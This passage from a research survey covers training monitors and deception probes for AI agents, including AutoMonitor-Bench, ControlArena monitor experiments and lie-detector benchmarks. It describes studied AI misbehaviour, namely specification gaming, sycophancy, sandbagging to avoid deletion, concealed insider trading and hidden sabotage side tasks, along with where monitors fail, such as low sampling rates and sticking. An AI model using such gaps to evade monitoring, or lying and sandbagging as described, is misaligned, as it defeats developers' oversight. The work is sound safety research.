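The labelled items also came from the same collections as the test items, so the experiment does not show how a calibrated detector would handle a third kind of unfamiliar harmless text or a new category of harm. Calibration could make new kinds of harm harder to detect, because it lowers the scores in groups where new harmless text tends to fall, and some new harm might fall there too.

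Before calibration, the simpler detector caught between 0% and 30% of the harmful text in this experiment, well below its recall in the main experiment, although the threshold allowed 5% false positives on familiar safe text in both. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the main results weight the three unsafe collections equally, while this experiment pools them, so the largest collection counts most.

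### What the sample-size theorem covers

Under the bound in the previous section, the amount of data a detector needs grows extremely quickly with the number of features. Chen and colleagues prove a much milder bound for their method. Their theorem limits how often, on safe inputs, the simpler detector fitted to a finite number of safe examples disagrees with an ideal version fitted to the exact distribution of safe text.

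Errors in estimating the centres cause part of the disagreement. This part is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. For a given accuracy, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of masked features that vary within a group. When the detector picks the mask, the total number of features also matters, but only through its logarithm. At 95% confidence, doubling the total from 16,384 would increase that part of the data requirement by about 5%.

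Real activations seem to have the structure that makes this useful. In LLaMA3, 22 directions were enough to capture 90% of the variation within the median group.

The theorem does not show that K-means will find the right groups. Its bound has separate terms for grouping errors, which may not be small. The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder was fitted to separate data, but the experiments used the same pool of safe text for both purposes. Finally, it covers only how accurately the detector learns what safe text looks like, not whether harmful text lies far from the centres. Chen and colleagues state that local sparsity alone cannot settle the latter. The result is therefore compatible with the impossibility theorems, which depend on whether harmful text lies far from the centres.

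### Training on unrelated outliers

Outlier exposure, the borderline case between harmless data alone and labelled harm, is several years older than this work. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced it, using outlier collections from which they had removed images that overlapped with the test data. They began with a network f that sorts normal items into classes, and added a second term to its loss function, the quantity that training reduces:

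average of L(f(x), y) over normal items + λ × average of L_OE over outliers

The first term is the usual penalty for putting an item x in the wrong class y. For a network with k classes, the second is

L_OE = −(1/k) × Σ log f_c(x′), summed over the classes c

where f_c(x′) is the probability the network gives to class c for an outlier x′. This is smallest when every class gets the same probability, so a ten-class network learns to give an outlier 10% for each class. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. At test time, the detector flags items for which even the most likely class has a low probability.

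Exposure to outliers during training greatly improved detection. Random photographs from the web raised the average AUROC of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 0.893 to 0.978 across several kinds of unfamiliar image. Sentences from Wikipedia raised the score of a network trained on film reviews from 0.616 to 0.893. Outliers helped even when they did not resemble the anomalies in the test. For example, a network for reading house numbers got better at spotting emojis after training on ordinary photographs.

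Outlier Exposure also helped with the density problem that Le Lan and Dinh analysed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a density model on CIFAR-10 and found that it usually assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs it had trained on. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.158. Outlier Exposure raised this to 0.758, which is above the 0.5 expected from chance but still far from reliable.

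The variety of outliers mattered more than their quantity. Increasing the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30 helped noticeably, but going beyond 50 hardly helped. Artificial outliers worked less well than real ones. When the outliers were normal images with added noise, the network soon memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Adding images from a generative network raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, while adding real photographs raised it to 0.972.

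Liznerski and colleagues later found that much smaller collections of outliers could suffice. They took 30 object classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, treated one class at a time as normal, and tested whether a detector could pick out the other 29. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the normal class from random photographs had an average AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.916 for the best earlier method using only normal images. The classifier could beat that method with about 256 random photographs as outliers.

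One experiment trained detectors on normal images and a single outlier. On ten ImageNet classes, the most useful outlier found by a search gave an AUROC of 0.793 with a method that also pulls the normal images together around a central point. With an ordinary classifier, the best single outlier gave 0.755 and the worst 0.263. The search used the test results to find these images, so a team without examples of the real anomalies could not have deliberately picked the good one. With fewer than about 8 random outliers on CIFAR-10, or 32 on ImageNet, the central-point method did better than the classifier, probably because it still learns something about what normal images have in common.

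Training on random photographs worked poorly when the anomalies were small defects in manufactured goods, such as a damaged screw. It gave AUROCs of only 0.66 to 0.70, while a competing method built on a pretrained network reached about 0.99. Outliers were also less efficient as training data when the normal data covered many classes instead of one. Both limits are relevant to AI safety, because normal traffic to a chatbot covers nearly every subject and a harmful request may differ from a harmless one in a single detail. Random web text would often look like normal traffic and would do little to help a detector learn that detail.

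Pretraining can replace training on outliers when it covers the relevant data. With no further training, the image model CLIP had an AUROC of 0.985 on CIFAR-10 and 0.999 on the ImageNet test. Its AUROC on handwritten digits was only 0.590, but training with outliers raised it to 0.960.

The collection of 80 million web images used in many of these experiments has since been withdrawn because of offensive content. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) replaced it with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and got almost the same average AUROC on CIFAR-10 (0.960, against 0.961 earlier). This supports the view that the size of an outlier collection matters little once the collection is varied enough.

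### When labelled anomalies make detection worse

Random outliers usually improved detection of other anomalies. Labelled examples of one specific anomaly are riskier. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) showed this with pictures of clothing. They treated tops as normal and trained a benign-only detector on 6,000 of them. It learned to map tops close to a fixed point and scored other items by their distance from it. They then trained a second version that also learned to push 600 labelled anomalies away from the point. Both versions had a false positive rate of 5%, and the figures are average recall over 100 runs.

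| Test item | Tops only | With labelled shirts | With labelled sneakers | With half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |

Training on labelled shirts made the detector much better at finding shirts and coats, but recall on boots fell from 92% to 29%, and detection of sneakers and trousers also got worse. This pattern resembles the one for harms A and B in the previous section. Training on labelled sneakers improved detection of all kinds of footwear and hardly worsened detection of other items.

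Ye and colleagues think the difference comes from how closely the labelled anomalies resemble the normal data. Sneakers already look unlike tops, so the detector can separate them from tops without changing its scores much. Shirts look very similar to tops, so the detector has to change its scores extensively to separate them, which affects everything else unevenly.

The same thing happened with a real security problem, the misuse of mobile-phone radio frequencies. A detector trained only on normal signals caught 99% of two kinds of wideband attack but almost none of two kinds of narrowband attack, which look much more like normal use. Training with labelled examples of one narrowband attack raised recall on the two narrowband kinds to 99% and 93%, but lowered it on the two wideband kinds to 38% and 50%. Testing the new detector only on the labelled attack would have missed this drop.

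The other experiments show similar signs. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave extra weight to the outliers that were hardest to tell from normal data, detection of the hardest anomalies improved, but detection of plain noise got slightly worse. In the single-outlier search by Liznerski and colleagues, images with colours similar to the normal class appeared more often among the worst outliers.

The size of the effect depends on the method. Ye and colleagues also tested autoencoders, which flag whatever they reconstruct badly. Training these with labelled shirts reduced recall on boots only from 98% to 90%, but recall on trousers fell from 59% to 7% in one version. Using both shirts and sneakers protected recall on boots but not on trousers, so a little variety in the labels doesn't always prevent the loss. Ye and colleagues trained small networks from scratch. A detector built on a large pretrained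 model starts with much better features and may lose less.

Reserving some of the permitted false alarms for a benign-only detector, as the previous section suggested, would also limit the loss. In the radio example, the old detector would keep catching wideband attacks and the new one would catch narrowband ones, provided both still worked at the stricter thresholds.

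## Experiments that hold back whole kinds of AI misbehaviour

Developers who train a language model as a monitor usually have examples of only some kinds of misbehaviour. They need to know whether training on those kinds helps detection of the rest or harms it, which is the risk Ye and colleagues found with labelled shirts.

Researchers test this by choosing a target kind of misbehaviour and leaving it out of the training data. Ideally they compare three monitors built from the same model. One has only a prompt, one has trained on other kinds of misbehaviour, and one has trained on the target itself. If their AUROCs on the target are 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, training on the other kinds has recovered

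(0.85 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 75%

of the possible gain. Without the prompted monitor, nobody would notice if training had made the model worse. Without the monitor trained on the target, nobody would know how much there was to gain.

### Monitors that rely on a prompt

AI companies already use prompted monitors on their own agents. Martin and Roger cite Anthropic's monitor, whose flags a researcher reviewed each week, and one that OpenAI described in 2026. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists separate monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code.

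By August the company was running two monitors over its internal traffic, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Claude Opus 4.6 checked all extended-thinking output from models in common agent software. Claude Opus 4.8, which also saw the prompts, checked 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents and about 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic. These rates limit recall however well the monitor is trained, since a monitor that checks 0.02% of traffic will miss about 99.98% of the one-off incidents in it.

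OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, according to the technology news site IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's red team, and none triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but employees can only report what they notice, so it is weak evidence about the monitor's recall on misbehaviour that is hard to see.

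How well a prompted monitor performs depends heavily on the prompt. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompting methods for judging the actions of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The test had 2,264 actions, and human annotators had labelled 1,000 of them as departures from what the user wanted. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, an earlier method called Task Shield caught 74% of these departures and wrongly flagged 37% of the other actions. The paper's own method, DeAction, caught 77% and wrongly flagged 7%.

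DeAction first prompts the model to judge whether an action is an obvious step in the user's task. If it isn't, a longer prompt has the model look for planted instructions on the screen, work out what the action does, predict its consequences and compare them with the user's goal. This cut false alarms to about a fifth without any training. The result of an experiment comparing a trained monitor with a prompted one therefore depends partly on how much work went into the prompt.

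Prompted monitors also detect some kinds of misbehaviour better than others. Ning and colleagues report that DeAction was best at spotting agents that obeyed planted instructions, which leave explicit clues on the screen. It was worse at spotting harmless but irrelevant actions and harm caused by the agent's own mistakes.

### A benchmark with three kinds of misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench*, which first appeared in January 2026, has 3,010 test items in three categories. Half the items are harmful, and each of these has a benign partner that responds to the same request.

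Safety and permission violations are the most explicit. Some are programs with security holes, paired with secure programs for the same task. Others are harmful answers to harmful questions, paired with answers that human raters preferred.

In the sycophancy and bias category, a misleading hint leads a model to the wrong answer. The researchers took questions with known answers and added hints, such as a user's remark that the answer is certainly D. To exclude ordinary mistakes, they kept only cases in which the model answered correctly without the hint and gave the suggested wrong answer with it.

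Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how a task is set or marked. In one example, a model must write a memo with three academic references and is told that the checker doesn't verify them. A model that invents the references is gaming the task. Two annotators reviewed the candidate responses, and a response counted as gaming only if both agreed. The researchers planted the loopholes because in natural cases it is often impossible to tell whether a model was cheating or incompetent. The test may therefore not resemble gaming as it occurs in practice.

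*AutoMonitor-Bench* first tested 22 language models as prompted monitors. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false positive rates (correlation −0.54). Changing the prompt often reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Asking GPT-4o-mini to quote evidence for its judgements lowered its overall miss rate from 36% to 25% but raised its false positive rate from 32% to 50%. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt had a similar effect on that model. On Qwen3-14B, though, the examples lowered the false positive rate from 39% to 29% and left the miss rate at 30%.

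They then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 153,581 further examples. Five parts account for all of these examples: insecure code, harmful answers, sycophantic answers, and sycophantic reasoning with and without the model's thinking shown. None of the examples contained specification gaming, so it is fair to call that behaviour "unseen".

These categories are not fully separate. In some of the sycophancy cues, a correct-looking answer appears in the question's metadata or in a fake security alert that says the information should not be accessible. A model that copies such an answer is doing something close to cheating on a test, so the monitors trained on sycophancy may have seen behaviour similar to specification gaming.

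### What training did to misses and false alarms

Training on insecure code cut the model's miss rate on insecure code from 59% to 0% and its false positive rate from 29% to 3%. But the same training raised its miss rate on specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. Training on the full set also raised that miss rate, to 70%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* concludes that fine-tuning mostly helps with similar misbehaviour and does not reliably carry over to unseen strategies.

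The miss rates alone make training look worse than it was, so the table adds the false positive rates on gaming in code. It also includes results from repeating the experiment on the larger Qwen3-8B. The last column estimates the AUROC from each pair of rates, assuming, as in the earlier transcript example, that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Monitor | Miss rate | False positive rate | Implied AUROC |
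|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, prompt only | 49% | 35% | 0.61 |
| 4B, trained on insecure code | 86% | 6% | 0.63 |
| 4B, trained on the full set | 70% | 7% | 0.75 |
| 8B, prompt only | 43% | 47% | 0.57 |
| 8B, trained on insecure code | 90% | 1% | 0.77 |
| 8B, trained on the full set | 78% | 0.7% | 0.88 |

The untrained monitors caught more gaming largely because they flagged more of everything. The untrained 8B model flagged 57% of the gaming and 47% of the honest work, which is only a little better than flagging at random. In a stream of 1,000,000 transcripts with 100 harmful ones, it would catch 57 and raise about 466,000 false alarms. After training on the full set, it would catch 22 and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Neither result is good, but a team could read 7,000 transcripts.

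So training may have made the models better at telling gaming from honest work but also much less likely to flag anything. If so, lowering the threshold would recover many of the missed cases. This inference rests on two error rates per model, and the implied AUROCs could be quite wrong if the real scores are not bell-shaped. The 0.7% rate also represents no more than about three benign items. A direct test would set every monitor to the same false positive rate and compare recall.

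The results on gaming outside code don't depend on that assumption. Training the 4B model on the full set clearly improved its performance on gaming in question-answering tasks, a kind of misbehaviour absent from the training data. False positives fell from 11% to 2%, while the miss rate barely changed, rising from 33% to 35%.

Training on sycophantic answers pushed the 4B model in the opposite direction and seems mainly to have made it more likely to flag anything. Its miss rate on gaming in code fell to 7%, but it also flagged 89% of the honest code. Even when checking for sycophancy, which it had been trained on, it wrongly flagged 66% of benign items, up from 5% before training.

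This makes it hard to predict how training a monitor on the available misbehaviour will affect its alarms on another kind. A team with no examples of gaming could reset the threshold using honest work of the relevant sort, as long as the monitor gives a score as well as a yes or no. But the team would not know how much gaming the monitor would then catch.

The experiment also lacks a monitor trained on specification gaming, so the remaining errors might occur because the training didn't fully transfer, or because a model of this size would make them even with such training.

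### Training on conversations about cyberattacks

Martin and Roger did train a monitor on the target, dangerous behaviour by AI agents, and their May 2026 results are more encouraging. Their main test used about 4,000 transcripts from ControlArena, a set of staged tasks in which an agent does the coding work a user requested and sometimes also a side task that nobody requested. The transcripts came from four settings. They used two for training and the other two for testing, so even the monitor trained on the target faced unfamiliar situations.

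To see what could substitute for these transcripts, they trained other copies of the model on each of three datasets. The first had about 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. The second was the same size and concerned chemical weapons. The third contained film reviews labelled positive or negative, a task they chose because it was irrelevant.

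In every case, the model received a prompt describing what to look for, followed by the text, and had to answer with a single token, 1 or 0. At test time, its score was the probability it gave to 1 divided by the total probability it gave to 1 and 0.

Training on the cyberattack conversations recovered 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent transcripts. The other datasets transferred less well to ControlArena. However, the training set had more than 40,000 cyberattack conversations and only about 3,000 agent transcripts, so one conversation helped far less than one transcript. This imbalance is realistic, since requests for help with hacking are much easier to find or invent than records of an agent sabotaging its user.

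The cyberattack data also helped when the training set included some agent transcripts. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on all of their agent transcripts plus increasing amounts of cyberattack data. Performance was still improving when the cyberattack conversations outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1, even though that ratio could have produced a model that detected only cyberattacks. This suggests that a team with a few thousand examples of the misbehaviour it cares about could benefit from adding related data, even in large quantities.

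A second test used reasoning traces from models answering a biology question, some of which were also secretly working on a maths problem. Training on the film reviews helped a surprising amount here. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration on this dataset. A bad threshold alone could not explain the gain, because their measures depend only on how the model ranks the traces. Practice at giving one-token verdicts, on any subject, seems to have improved the ranking. Some of the gain from cyberattack data may come from the same practice and have little to do with harm.

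One experiment, in which the models summarised agent transcripts instead of classifying them, gives some evidence about what the training changed. A model trained on agent transcripts mentioned the hidden side tasks more often and was more likely to describe them as suspicious. A model trained on cyberattack conversations mentioned them no more often than before, but was more likely to call them suspicious when it did. The cyberattack data apparently taught the model to treat actions it already noticed as more suspicious. That would help with a new kind of misbehaviour only if the model already noticed the signs of it.

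The benefits also persisted despite changes in how the model gave its answer. After training on one-token answers about cyber harm, Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.94 when it could reason before giving a verdict. Rewording the prompt, or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0, made no difference to the trained monitor. Another experiment used training data made up of cyberattack requests containing text meant to mislead the classifier. This training made the monitor more resistant to similar text in agent transcripts, though the effect depended on the training settings.

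All of these results involved some exposure to the misbehaviour. The prompt for the agent transcripts described side tasks, sabotage and attempts to escape oversight, and listed signs of each. Martin and Roger also used training runs on agent transcripts to choose the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. They picked the rate that worked best on the ControlArena test set and found that performance was very sensitive to this choice. A team with no agent transcripts could not choose the rate this way, so the 75% figure may be somewhat higher than such a team should expect.

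Another experiment used no labels. The model reasoned about each item in a dataset and gave a verdict, and was then trained to give its own verdicts as one-token answers. After five repetitions of this process, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels. This could save a team the work of labelling, but the dataset still has to contain the misbehaviour.

### Overflowing and sticking

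Martin and Roger found two ways a monitor can learn the wrong rule from its training data and then ignore part of its prompt.

Researchers call one of these effects overflowing. They trained a model on cyberattack conversations, always with a prompt that asked about cyberattacks. Every harmful conversation in the training data was about cyberattacks, so the rules "flag cyberattacks" and "flag anything harmful" gave the same answers. When they later gave the model requests about chemical weapons or misinformation and still asked "Is this a cyber attack?", it began to flag these too, acting as a general harm detector.

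The model sticks to its trained answer when the text is of a familiar kind but the question changes. Martin and Roger gave the trained model cyberattack conversations like those in its training and asked, "Is the user French?" The model could answer this correctly before training, but afterwards it kept answering yes for conversations that involved a cyberattack. During training, such text had always required the same kind of verdict, so the model could answer correctly without using the question.

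Overflowing can be useful to a team worried about unknown harms, as when a cyberattack monitor also reacts to chemical weapons. The same tendency might explain part of the monitor's success on agent transcripts, though Martin and Roger don't test this. But overflowing is a nuisance when a team needs separate monitors for separate policies, or when the prompt permits something that resembles a forbidden act. Sticking has no such advantage, because a team that discovers a new kind of misbehaviour in familiar text could update the prompt and still get the old verdicts.

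Further training in following general instructions mostly fixed both problems. The model became less confident that a chemical weapons request was a cyberattack and that cyberattackers were French, and it lost only a little accuracy on the original task. This probably worked because a varied set of instructions rewards the model for reading each one. These results don't show whether the gain on agent transcripts survives the extra training as well as accuracy on the original task does, which matters more to a team that has no such transcripts.

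Martin and Roger got much better results by finishing the classification training before the instruction training than by shuffling the two together. The improvement lasted through all of the instruction training. Responses in the instruction data averaged about 4,000 tokens, while each classification example trained the model on a single token, so the 200,000 instruction examples supplied 800 million tokens and the 3,000 classification examples only 3,000. Each training step averages over all the tokens in a batch, so when the two are shuffled, the classification examples hardly affect the training. Giving each classification token 125 times its normal weight also helped.

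This is an argument against building a separate specialised monitor. A developer could instead include classification data in a general model's normal training, and keep most of the benefit as well as the model's ability to follow new prompts.

### Why the two experiments disagree

On a quick reading, one experiment found that training a monitor on available misbehaviour makes it worse at detecting other kinds, while the other found that such training recovers most of the possible gain. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results, and only some have been tested.

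The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. *AutoMonitor-Bench* counts yes-or-no answers, so a monitor that starts answering yes less often can get a higher miss rate even if it ranks the items better. Martin and Roger use AUROC, which depends only on the ranking and so isn't affected by such a shift. The implied AUROCs in the table agree in direction with Martin and Roger's results, but nobody has confirmed them by scoring the trained monitors from the first experiment at several thresholds.

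Model size is a weak explanation. The 8B model showed the same rise in misses on gaming as the 4B model, and Qwen3-8B also benefited from a mix of 14 parts cyberattack data to one part agent transcripts. A much larger model might resist harmful side effects better. Martin and Roger found that classification training survived later instruction training better in a 235-billion-parameter model than in the 8B one, but that finding is about how long a skill lasts, not how far it transfers.

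The similarity of the training data to the target matters, and there is some experimental evidence for this. Training on cyberattack conversations helped more on agent transcripts than training on chemical weapons or film reviews did. But this ranking was judged by eye from only three datasets, which also differ in other ways, so it doesn't establish a general rule. Similarity can also hurt when the text looks familiar but the right verdict depends on something new, because the monitor may keep applying its old rule. For example, insecure code and code that games its tests both appear as short programs, so a monitor trained to look for security holes might pass a program that cheats its tests because it has no security holes.

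The pattern of errors fits this account. After training on insecure code, the 4B model's miss rate rose by 37 percentage points on gaming in code but by only 14 on gaming in answers to questions. The 8B model showed a similar difference. The account is still a conjecture, since the benchmark's developers did not try to separate sticking from a general tendency to raise fewer alarms.

The prompts also differed. Martin and Roger told the monitor what to look for each time, while the basic prompt in *AutoMonitor-Bench* tells it to do a "safety and integrity audit" of a student's reasoning and answer and to say whether they contain misbehaviour, without specifying what kind. A model trained on thousands of examples in which misbehaviour meant insecure code may well not apply the word to invented references. Naming the new target might therefore restore a good deal of recall, and developers of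 guard models hope for the same effect when they give a model a new written policy. However, neither experiment compared a specific prompt with a vague one after the same training, and the French example shows that a trained model can ignore even a very clear question.

The benign examples may also have mattered. Martin and Roger generated their cyberattack data using the same imaginary users for harmful and benign conversations. The benign ones included students learning about attacks and professionals testing systems with permission, so a model could not succeed by flagging every mention of hacking. *AutoMonitor-Bench* required matched pairs for its test items but not for its training items. Without pairs, a monitor can learn which topics tend to go with misbehaviour instead of what the misbehaviour is. This could explain why the monitor trained on sycophantic answers flagged so many honest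 ones, but so could an excess of harmful examples or a badly chosen learning rate.

One experiment could settle most of these questions. The monitors trained on insecure code and on the full set would be given a prompt that describes specification gaming, and their recall would be compared with the untrained model's at the same false positive rate. Repeating this with matched pairs in training, and again with instruction training afterwards, would show how much each contributes. The experiment would also need a monitor trained on specification gaming, to show how much recall could improve.

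## Experiments on lie and deception detectors

Deception is the misbehaviour for which real examples are hardest to get. Nobody has a collection of confirmed cases in which an AI model tried to mislead its developers for its own purposes. Researchers therefore train detectors on lies they requested or provoked, and hope the detectors will also catch spontaneous ones. Whether they do is important because a model that deceives successfully could hide any other misbehaviour.

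### How a deception probe works

Many of these detectors are linear probes. The best-known training method comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried two sets of training data, one of which uses pairs of instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps.

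1. The developer takes a factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and presents it twice as if it were the model's own reply. In one copy the model has instructions to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other a deceptive one.
2. A program records the model's activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. At "The blue whale is the", the text does not yet show whether the statement will be true.
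3. Logistic regression finds weights w and a constant b that make the score w · h + b high for activations h recorded under the deceptive instruction and low for the others. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.
4. To score a new reply, the program averages the scores of its tokens. The threshold is the score that only 1% of ordinary chat replies exceed.

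A simpler version finds the direction without regression, by subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. If the honest average were (1, 2) and the deceptive average were (3, 1), the direction would be (2, −1), and the averages would score 0 and 5 respectively.

Both copies contain the same words, so the probe trains on instructions to deceive but never on a completed lie. Setting the threshold doesn't require any examples of lies either. Apollo's other training set did contain deceptive replies, from simple role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

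### What Apollo's probes caught

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations. In one, the model acts as a trading bot that uses an insider tip and then hides this from its boss. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. A threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

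They nevertheless judged the probes insufficient as a robust defence, partly because a probe sometimes reacted to the topic of deception when the model had no intent to deceive. The 1% false positive rate comes from chats unrelated to deception, so it is a poor estimate of how often the probe would flag a novelist or a fraud investigator. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe built the same way flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The probe may have been reacting to honesty in a role that called for a lie.

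The recall figure was also too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match the published performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary chats, when it should first have averaged the scores within each chat. After they corrected this, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have been too low, flagging more than 1% of ordinary chats. The error does not affect the AUROCs.

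Even at 73%, a probe trained on a few hundred plain facts was detecting concealed insider trading. If this result held generally, developers would hardly need examples of the deceptions they want to detect.

### Liars' Bench

This result did not hold generally. Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on lies that differ in what the model is lying about and why. Cooney and colleagues report that probes like Apollo's performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings, as did an older method that asks the model unrelated questions after a suspected lie.

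Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on separate data that included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four settings from Liars' Bench, using the model Mistral Small 3.1. The table also gives their estimate of the best achievable result for each setting, from a probe trained on half of that setting's data and tested on the other half. The two AUROCs in each cell are for a shallower and a deeper layer.

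| The lie | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, as instructed | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The probes in the last column read the activations after a follow-up question about deception, so the comparison isn't exact. But the other probes performed no better overall when they did the same.

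The result in the bottom row is much worse than guessing, because the probe usually scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie. Reversing its scores would make it a decent detector, but a team would need labelled examples of this kind of lie to know to do that.

Training on more varied lies did not solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues compared probes trained on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations, all three, or none of them. Training on all three was not the best choice in any setting.

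Probes transfer much better when only the form of the lie changes. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies in English had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and that the result held when the prompts were equally long. Probes also transferred between role-play lies and a bluffing game, and between model families, though the evidence across model families is weaker because controlling for length gave mixed results.

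### Detectors fine-tuned on models' own lies

Detectors may have failed on Liars' Bench because researchers had trained them on lies the model didn't produce itself. For instance, the statements in Apollo's instruction pairs came from a dataset. To test this idea, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. Most of the examples came from 12 settings designed to make models lie in their own words.

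Some settings use questions from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. In these, a model states a fact correctly when asked neutrally and then contradicts it in a role that gives it a reason to lie. In the sandbagging settings, models hide an ability. For example, one model picks a bad chess move after its instructions say that its developers will delete it if its chess rating gets too high. In a third group, models agree with a user's mistake. In a fourth, models give false explanations. The model sees examples in which a star marks the right answer, chooses a starred wrong answer, and then justifies the choice without mentioning the star.

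To show that a statement was a lie, the researchers needed evidence that the model believed otherwise. They first asked the question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief. They then put the model under pressure, asked again, and checked whether the new answer contradicted the first. In some settings they also challenged the model to see whether it would repeat the claim. Finally, GPT-5 reviewed the cases, with access to the correct answers and other details of each setting.

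The review changed about 25% of the labels, many of them in sycophancy cases. A model that is unsure of an answer may switch answers at random when the wording of a question changes, and the original labels counted every switch towards the user's opinion as a lie. In a related setting, where models judged messages presented as their own, 46% of labels were unstable. The reviewed labels are uncertain too. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 100% of sycophancy cases, but on only 70% of false explanations and 60% of cases from games, and the annotator checked about ten examples of each.

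Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3 family to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" with a single token. They trained on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples per run, and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data, but levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples.

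If the untrained model's AUROC was also 0.60 on the types left out, and training on them would have raised it to 0.95, the detectors recovered between 29% and 43% of the possible gain. Martin and Roger's monitors trained on cyberattack conversations recovered 75%. The true share for lies may be lower, since Hopkins and colleagues write that their detectors barely beat a prompted model on new types of lie.

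Transfer depended on how similar two settings looked, and combining more datasets did not improve it. A detector trained on one kind of sycophancy did reasonably well on others, and training on one task in which models denied having an ability helped with the chess setting. But detectors trained on other types of lie almost never caught sandbagging.

Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on its own transcripts with no training. Part of this result may reflect the test, so it may be a weaker argument against collecting lies than it appears. In some multi-turn debates the system prompt told the model to lie, and any monitor that can read the prompt will detect that instruction. The labels also came from a large language model, which may make the same mistakes as the monitor. In addition, the monitor's pretraining data included lies, and some of its prompts defined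 ten kinds of lie. Fine-tuning experiments on the larger models were inconclusive because there was so little room for improvement.

### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues suggest, first, that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. A model that followed the star might write its explanation from the content of the question alone. Training it to confess would then be useless, because the label would depend on information the model doesn't have. In support, they found that models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. But this result could also come from reluctance to break character, which they mention as another possible cause.

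Another possibility is that some of the supposed lies came from a habit of agreeing with users, without any intent to mislead. A detector trained on those examples would then learn to recognise agreement rather than deception. The unstable sycophancy labels are consistent with this explanation.

The last explanation is that the pressure changed what the model believed. While playing a company's press officer, a model might treat the company's version of events as true. The detector would then learn to recognise a change of role, which could explain why training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

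All three explanations are consistent with high scores on familiar lies, because each setting has surface features that separate its lies from its honest answers. No experiment has isolated any of the three, and the fine-tuning used one family of models and one lightweight training method.

### One probe or many

If lies have little in common, a separate detector for each type might work better. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions used to describe dishonesty to the model, the facts the statements were about, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. A second experiment, on Llama 3.3 70B, gave similar figures.

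They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Apollo's standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on a small validation set | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen from the test results | 0.797 |

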